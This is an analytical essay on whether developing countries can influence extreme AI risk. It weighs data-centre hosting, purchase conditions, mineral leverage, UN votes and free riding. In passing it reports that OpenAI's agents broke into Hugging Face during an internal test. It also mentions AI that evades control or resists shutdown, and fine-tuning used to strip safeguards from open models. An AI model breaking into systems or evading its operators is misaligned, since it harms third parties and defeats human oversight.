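Chakravarthy understandably takes comfort from humanity's survival of the nuclear age so far, which is some evidence against a high risk of nuclear war. If the chance of nuclear war had been 10% in every year since 1945, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would have been about 1 in 5,000, so the yearly risk was almost certainly lower than 10%.

But survival cannot show that the risk was small. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the chance of getting through the same 81 years without one would have been 44%, so survival would not have been surprising. If that risk continued, a child born today who would otherwise live to 81 would be more likely than not to see a nuclear war. In *Aakash Singh Rathore*, a Hindustan Times interview with the Indian philosopher, he argues that the odds of civilisation ending approach certainty over long periods as more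 people gain access to tools that could end it. That is correct unless people can keep reducing the yearly risk.

Even the limited lesson from 1945 depends on the fact that a nuclear war, unlike extinction, would probably leave survivors to record it. Philosophers disagree about how much people can learn about extinction risk from having survived so far. Near misses are more informative. A count of wars alone would show 1983 as a safe year, but that September a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a warning of incoming American missiles and correctly judged it to be false.

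Some Indian commentators make the broader claim that humanity has always learned to manage dangerous technology, from fire to nuclear energy. Waslekar and colleagues respond that people often manage such dangers badly, citing wildfires in rich countries, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the Covid pandemic. But humanity survived all of these and could improve its reactors and vaccines afterwards. Swoboda and colleagues write that if superintelligent AI does threaten humanity's existence, people probably get only one chance to respond correctly.

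Chakravarthy's appeal to culture has a different weakness. When he asked whether we will use the technology to uplift life or as a weapon to destroy it, he assumed that people will control how it is used, which they would not if they lost control of it. For example, nobody at OpenAI decided to use its agents as a weapon against Hugging Face.

### Positions that join both concerns

Wiaterek and colleagues argue that safety helps a developing country to innovate. They write that Kenyans took up the mobile payment service M-PESA because its security and institutional backing made them trust it. They blame neglect of local risks for the failure of a nuclear plant at Bataan, on which the Philippines spent more than $2 billion and which never operated. A 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies cost about 2.4% of the country's annual output, and AI could make such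 attacks more frequent.

The argument appeals to a ministry that wants growth, but the evidence is uneven. M-PESA began in 2007 with the central bank's informal consent, years before Kenya had a full law on payments, so it can also serve as an example of light regulation. The commentary puts the cost of cybercrime to Africa in 2021 at 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, but Africa's GDP is between $2 trillion and $3 trillion a year, so $4.12 billion is well below 1%.

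The link to extreme risk is also weak. Wiaterek and colleagues define AI safety to include everything from bias to catastrophic misuse, but their examples concern trust, local conditions and cyberattacks. Good safety rules for a payment app would help a shopkeeper in Kisumu trust it, but they would not help a laboratory in California control its newest model.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other existential risks worse, even if nobody ever builds an AI with dangerous goals of its own. For example, a government that has lost public trust after years of deepfakes would struggle to persuade people to follow its advice in an engineered pandemic. On this view, work against disinformation also helps, in a small way, to prevent catastrophe.

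Ashby's *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy* calls on governments to address both kinds of risk and suggests working through the UN and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group made up mostly of developing countries. It does not explain how a small ministry should divide its time between them. Measures that serve both purposes would help, since incident reports, activity logs and independent tests can reveal a biased model as well as one that evades its operators.

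Campaigners from the South have begun to combine the two as well. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) appeared on 31 July, a few weeks after the joint statement, with the same two coalitions among its five sponsors. It calls for bans or moratoriums on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, and AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. It warns that the risk of harm rises as AI agents operate across more applications and devices, but it does not discuss AI that resists being shut down.

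In *Ahimsa against extinction*, Kumar (2026) asks India to confront both the dangers of superintelligence and its concentration in two countries. These aims can conflict. The two coalitions want open models and publicly funded computing centres so that a few American and Chinese companies no longer control AI. Someone who mainly fears extinction may prefer that only a few closely watched laboratories have the most capable models, because nobody can recall a model once it is openly released. The conflict is limited to systems near the frontier and does not arise for, say, a small translation model for rural clinics.

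## The belief that countries without frontier AI have no influence

A minister in Kenya or Bangladesh could accept that AI might cause human extinction and still do nothing about it, believing that their government cannot influence the few laboratories, mostly in the United States and China, that create the danger. If that belief is correct, any effort the government spends on the problem is wasted, and the money would do more good elsewhere, such as in health care.

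Unlike the argument from poverty, the argument from lack of influence applies even if the risk is near. If it is correct, it justifies the neglect as well as explaining it. New evidence of danger would not weaken it, because a country with no influence over the risk gains none when the estimated risk rises from 10% to 50%. But the argument holds only if the country's influence is close to zero. A country with a little influence has to consider whether using it is worth the resources required.

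There is little evidence that ministers hold this belief. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, found it mainly among people who work on AI governance, most of whom study the United States, China and Europe. They give the example of Open Philanthropy, then by far the largest funder in the field, which said it preferred to hire specialists in the AI policy of the US, the EU, Britain and China. The belief may affect developing countries indirectly, because funders and researchers who hold it give little attention to those countries' governments.

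### What AI companies need from other countries

Abungu, Malonza and Adan work with the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group with roots in Kenya. They argue that some countries in the Global South could matter a good deal. Three of their four reasons concern how companies build AI.

One reason countries without frontier AI can have influence is that companies need somewhere to train their models. Training does not require constant communication with users, so a data centre can be far from them, in a country with cheap land and generous tax breaks. The host government could require reports of large training runs, inspect sites at random and fine companies that failed to report. A state that owns a supercomputer, as India does, could also require developers to pause training when a model shows dangerous abilities.

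The idea that countries can gain influence over AI by hosting data centres now applies to only a few of them. A 2023 paper took ten megawatts as the minimum for a site that could train the most capable models, but the largest sites now draw around a hundred times as much. The United Arab Emirates, where G42 is building a five-gigawatt campus with American partners, is a plausible host, while Kenya is not. Hosts' influence is also limited because they want the investment, and a company that dislikes one host's rules can look for another. The US government can also put pressure on hosts through its control of chip exports. The paper expected India to keep its access to the best chips, but in January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits that would have covered India. The Trump administration dropped them that May.

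Companies also use workers in poorer countries for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The firm Sama hired Kenyans to label data for about $13 to $16 a day. Abungu, Malonza and Adan suggest that governments raise the minimum wage for such work, or tax the industry, to make very capable AI more expensive to build.

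Higher wages would be good for Kenyan labellers but would probably achieve little else. A thousand workers at $16 a day cost about $4 million a year, so doubling their pay would add another $4 million, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. The researchers concede that the leading companies may simply pay. Worse, the extra cost would fall on safety work, because the researchers also describe human feedback as arguably the best known way to make models behave as intended. Companies could respond by using less human feedback or by having other AI systems give it instead.

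The remaining technical reason is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further for a new purpose. By 2023 a new method had cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, which fits on a single chip. An engineer in Bengaluru or Lagos could use this method to remove the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model. The three researchers want developers who adapt the most advanced models to assess the risks and report them to the government, and to seek approval before releasing a model if the danger is severe or very uncertain.

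A country has real authority here because its laws bind its own engineers. However, anyone elsewhere can download the same model, so the country can only make sure that those engineers do not add to the danger. As with the other technical reasons, the strongest examples are India and Singapore, though Singapore is a rich country rather than a developing one.

### Protection at home

A minister who cannot influence a Californian laboratory might focus on protecting the country instead. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that such efforts "may have limited usefulness". People can get around a ban on an online model with a virtual private network, and even China's internet firewall does not block everything. A government could try to slow a dangerous system by targeting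 the data centres that run it, but it would not know which ones they were, and they might be abroad. Regulators also have few experts and little money.

They conclude that these countries should act while the technology is still being developed. Governments should appoint expert groups to study highly capable AI specifically, address its risks in national and regional policies, and form coalitions to pressure the leading companies and Western states. Researchers and civil society groups can press both their own governments and foreign ones.

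Influence abroad is more valuable to a country with weak defences at home, but weak defences do not give it that influence. Study groups and national policies prepare a government to act, but they put no pressure on AI developers. A coalition of countries might, but Abungu and colleagues do not explain what it could offer or threaten.

Countries without frontier AI can also do somewhat more to protect themselves at home than this belief suggests. People can get around a chatbot ban with a virtual private network, but hospitals can still keep paper forms in case their software fails. Electricity companies can keep a manual way to run the grid, tax offices can store copies of their records offline, and laboratories can watch for unusual diseases. These measures would help with a limited loss of control or an engineered virus, and they don't require any foreign company's agreement. They would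 not protect against an AI system capable of killing everyone, so the argument that these countries have no influence over extinction risk still needs an answer.

### Conditions on buying AI

Most AI rules bind developers, so they depend on the few states where the developers are based. A country that only buys AI can still set rules for any system used in its market, such as risk assessments, certification, insurance and conditions on government contracts, and developers that want its customers have to comply. Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), written by Sundeep Waslekar and his team, calls this "demand-side governance". In January 2026 the group wanted India to demand a security report on imported models, and six months later it proposed that many countries set conditions together.

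Recent cases suggest that countries without frontier AI have some influence over the companies that build it. In January 2026 Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. xAI restricted the image feature that month, and both countries had restored access by early February. Britain, the European Union and California were also pressing xAI, so the restriction cannot be attributed to Indonesia and Malaysia alone. In Brazil, Meta suspended some AI features in 2024 after being ordered to stop training AI on Brazilians' data. It resumed the training after agreeing to inform users and let them refuse.

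In both cases a large developing country got a company to change a product already on sale. Getting a company to change how it trains its next model is harder, and a buyer's bargaining position is weak in several ways. India has a huge number of ChatGPT users, but many pay nothing. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering Indians a year of a paid plan for free, which suggests that it badly wants the market but does not yet earn much there. A company might be willing to lose the market in a country with a tenth of India's population. Such a country might also face retaliation, since President Trump threatened in August 2025 to put tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules hurt American technology firms.

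A more basic limit is that conditions on sale apply only once a model reaches the market. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which an import check in Jakarta would not have prevented. Buyers could address this by setting conditions on the developer as well as the product. For example, a group of governments could agree to sign contracts only with companies that let outsiders test their unreleased models and that report serious incidents during testing. Enforcing this would not require an internet firewall either, because companies could not use a virtual private network to evade a condition on government contracts.

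The Group wants to turn the idea into a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, which Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes as having five parts:

- an accord that defines unacceptable systems, including those "capable of irreversible loss of human control";
- a protocol with common standards for identifying and managing frontier risks;
- an exchange for reports of incidents, near misses and safety failures;
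- an insurance facility, whose insurers would demand strict safety standards before covering a system;
- a "two-key" rule, under which the developer and an independent body must both approve the release of the most dangerous scientific models.

The reporting exchange looks most useful for a country without a testing laboratory. According to The Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report*, companies would have to report serious incidents within about 72 hours, including cases where a system went beyond its intended limits. The ban would be much harder to apply, because nobody has a reliable test for whether a system could permanently escape control. Like import conditions, the two-key rule covers the release of a model but not its use inside the company.

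Waslekar also suggested that countries treat any model trained with 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations as high-risk, according to ICT4Peace, a foundation that co-hosted the report's launch in Geneva on 6 July. A buyer could not measure how much computing went into training a model without the developer's help. A smaller model fine-tuned for a dangerous purpose might fall below the threshold.

The Group speaks of convergence because it argues that countries already agree on the worst risks. This is optimistic about Brazil and South Africa, which it names as large markets with power over developers. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, a GCSP article on the report, counts Brazil among the countries that have passed a law, but Brazil's AI bill is still stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. Neither Brazil nor South Africa has yet included extreme risk in its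 domestic AI policy, so both would have to decide that they want protection from it before they could bargain for it.

### Minerals

Some African politicians think the continent's mines give it more power than its markets do. Mbali Hlophe, who chairs a committee on digital government in the legislature of South Africa's Gauteng province, argues this in *Africa must not only fuel the AI revolution, it must shape it* (Daily Maverick, 2026). AI hardware contains cobalt from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, platinum-group metals from South Africa, lithium from Zimbabwe and graphite from Mozambique. Without these minerals, she writes, "the global AI supply chain collapses". She wants governments to sell them only to buyers that comply with international AI safety standards, transfer technology and invest in African research and skills.

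Cutting off all mineral supplies would probably disrupt AI development, but AI accounts for a small share of demand for most minerals. FP Analytics (2025) cites estimates from the International Energy Agency that new data centres could raise world demand in 2030 by about 2% for copper, 3% for rare earths and up to 11% for gallium. Nearly all gallium comes from China. Cobalt and lithium go mainly into batteries for cars and phones, so an export ban would affect carmakers long before it affected OpenAI. Chip companies need small amounts and can outbid almost anyone, so they would be among the last to run short. To target AI alone, an exporting country would have to trace its metal through foreign refineries to a particular data centre.

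Mineral exporters do have some power. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt. It stopped exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, and the price more than doubled. China also restricted exports of rare earths that year and won concessions from the United States. But the Congolese government wanted a better price, and that is much easier to get than a change in how another industry tests its software. China could press harder because it both mines and refines the minerals. In Africa, foreign companies have done most of the mining, as SSRC, an American research council, points out.

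A government that did find a way to use minerals as leverage over AI companies would have to choose what to ask for. Hlophe's list includes safety standards, but also investment and skills, which bring jobs and votes, so negotiators would probably give up the safety standards first.

### Votes and standards

The fourth reason that Abungu, Malonza and Adan give is that developing countries have a large majority at the United Nations and have used it before. When the UN set up its trade and development conference, the Group of 77 got the conference to decide by consensus, so that rich members could not ignore the rest.

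The example of drug patents is more instructive. In 2001, developing countries got the World Trade Organization to declare that its patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health. Many Africans with HIV could not afford brand-name treatment, which cost more than $10,000 a year. The countries had a good moral argument, but they also had an alternative supplier, an Indian company that was offering the same treatment for about $350 a year.

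For AI, the alternative supplier is often a Chinese company that gives its models away. A country that wants cheaper access can therefore threaten to stop buying from American companies. This alternative is less helpful to a country that wants safer models, because anyone can download an open-weight model without signing a contract or accepting its conditions.

The UN General Assembly cannot impose binding rules on states or companies, but it can create institutions. In August 2025 it set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. When it appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Countries without frontier AI now have a source of evidence that no company owns, although the panel has no right to enter AI laboratories. The Security Council can issue binding orders,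 but the United States and China can each veto them.

Votes can also make the danger worse if the countries casting them oppose safety measures. Abungu, Malonza and Adan ask what would happen if developing countries came to believe that highly capable AI was crucial to their development. They might then oppose limits on it, much as some resisted cuts in carbon emissions that they thought would hold back growth.

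Technical standards are a less noticed source of influence. In the International Organization for Standardization, every national body that participates fully in a committee has one vote, so Kenya's counts as much as Germany's. Under World Trade Organization rules, members are supposed to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist. A country that required AI agents to keep activity logs would therefore be safer from trade complaints if an international standard described such logs. But drafting a standard takes years of meetings, and companies send far more experts than poor countries can. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), few firms have adopted formal AI standards, and many follow unofficial industry frameworks that are published sooner. Voting on a standard that companies ignore gives a country little influence unless governments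 also require compliance in the AI products they buy.

### A country of 50 million

Each of these forms of influence is weak for a single country, so the question is how weak they can be and still be worth using. Suppose a country has 50 million people and there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. The expected number of deaths is 500,000 in that country and 80 million in a world of 8 billion people. Suppose also that the country can reduce the risk by one part in 100,000 acting alone, while a coalition can reduce it by one part in 1,000.

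| | Chance of extinction afterwards | Expected lives saved in the country | Expected lives saved worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country acts alone | 0.99999% | 5 | 800 |
| A coalition acts | 0.999% | 500 | 80,000 |

A country acting alone has far too small an effect for anyone to notice, but it saves 800 lives on average, so its efforts are not wasted even if it has very little influence. But 795 of those lives are in other countries. If the same money would save 50 people at home through vaccination, a government that counts only its own citizens will choose the vaccines, though the world would be better off if it worked on AI. Every other government of that size faces the same choice. If they all choose vaccines, nobody works on the risk, and all of them are worse off than if they had cooperated.

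Economists call this free riding, and forming a coalition does not necessarily end it. Suppose 40 countries of this size join, each giving up vaccinations that would have saved 50 lives, and the coalition saves 500 lives in each country. If one member leaves and the coalition's effect shrinks by a fortieth, that country loses only 12.5 of the 500 lives and can save 50 through vaccination instead. Each member is therefore tempted to leave the work to the other 39. The temptation disappears if the coalition works only above a certain size, for instance because companies ignore a smaller market, and any departure would take it below that size. A country that left would then lose all 500 lives.

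Free riding is a much weaker excuse for India, which has 1.4 billion people, or 17.5% of the world's population, compared with 0.6% for the country in the example. Reducing the risk by one part in 100,000 would save 140 expected lives in India and only about 34 in the United States. If governments cared about extinction in proportion to the number of citizens they could lose, India and China would be leading the work to prevent it.

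Nobody knows whether the risk is 1%, and the sizes of the reductions are invented, though the answer depends on them. If a country's real influence were one part in a billion, it would save less than one expected life worldwide, and the minister who preferred clinics would be right. Influence could also do harm. For example, strict conditions on careful developers might send customers to careless ones. On the other hand, the table leaves out future generations, disasters short of extinction, and side benefits such as incident reports that help a bank regulator catch fraud. Free riding is less of a problem with these side benefits because a country keeps much of their value for itself, as it does with backups for its hospitals.

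### What developing countries have asked for together

Members of such a coalition would need to ask for lower risk, but at their joint meetings, developing countries have mostly asked for access to AI and a say in its rules.

At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, most African governments backed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. Its best-known proposal was a $60 billion fund for computing, skills and African AI companies. The declaration also aimed to make Africa a leader in ethical and trustworthy AI, though systemic risk got less attention at the summit.

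India organized the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 around seven themes. Safe and trusted AI was one of them, alongside others such as inclusion, science and wider access to computing. The declaration, which both the United States and China supported, called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. A government could read those words as covering loss of control, or just as easily as covering only cybersecurity and chatbot accuracy.

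The first UN Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July. The resolution that created it lists subjects such as safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in capacity, human rights, open-source models and human oversight, which is the closest of these to loss of control. But at the meeting, the Indian and Costa Rican ministers spoke about capacity and evidence.

In their September declaration, the BRICS leaders did not specify which risks they wanted to mitigate. Cyril Ramaphosa was more specific and proposed independent scientific evaluation of AI. His proposal would be relevant to extinction risk even if it did not mention it, because outside scientists who could examine unreleased models might find signs that a system evades control, and countries with no laboratory of their own would learn of them. If the companies accepted the proposal, it would reduce extreme risk more than any other joint or national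 demand that developing countries made that year.

At the UN General Assembly later that month, 128 delegations spoke about AI, up from only five delegations four years earlier, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). The earlier figure predates ChatGPT, so much of the increase reflects how common AI has become. Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the debate, said many delegations had asked, "Who designs it, who benefits? Who bears the risks". John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, warned that badly governed AI could deepen inequality, "expose critical systems", displace workers and leave poorer countries dependent. Briceño was describing bad governance in general, though an exposed power grid could also be part of a loss-of-control disaster.

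The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said at a Security Council session, which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also attended, that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" of technology from elsewhere, or made to accept standards they had little part in shaping. Her country has more cobalt than any other, but in the remarks The Straits Times quotes, she demanded fairness and did not use the cobalt to bargain for safety.

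Some texts, such as the Bletchley declaration and the September 2026 appeal for binding safety measures, do mention the risk of extinction or loss of control. But Britain led the drafting of the declaration, and most developing countries did not join the appeal.

Free riding may help explain the pattern. A country that obtains computing chips or a committee seat keeps the benefit, while a safer model in California protects everyone, including people whose governments never asked for it. The demand for a voice is also reasonable, because a country with no seat at a negotiation cannot raise loss of control there. But a country with a seat may still not raise it. The Straits Times also reports a World Bank estimate that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade. A minister who believes that has a strong reason to use the seat to ask for more AI sooner.
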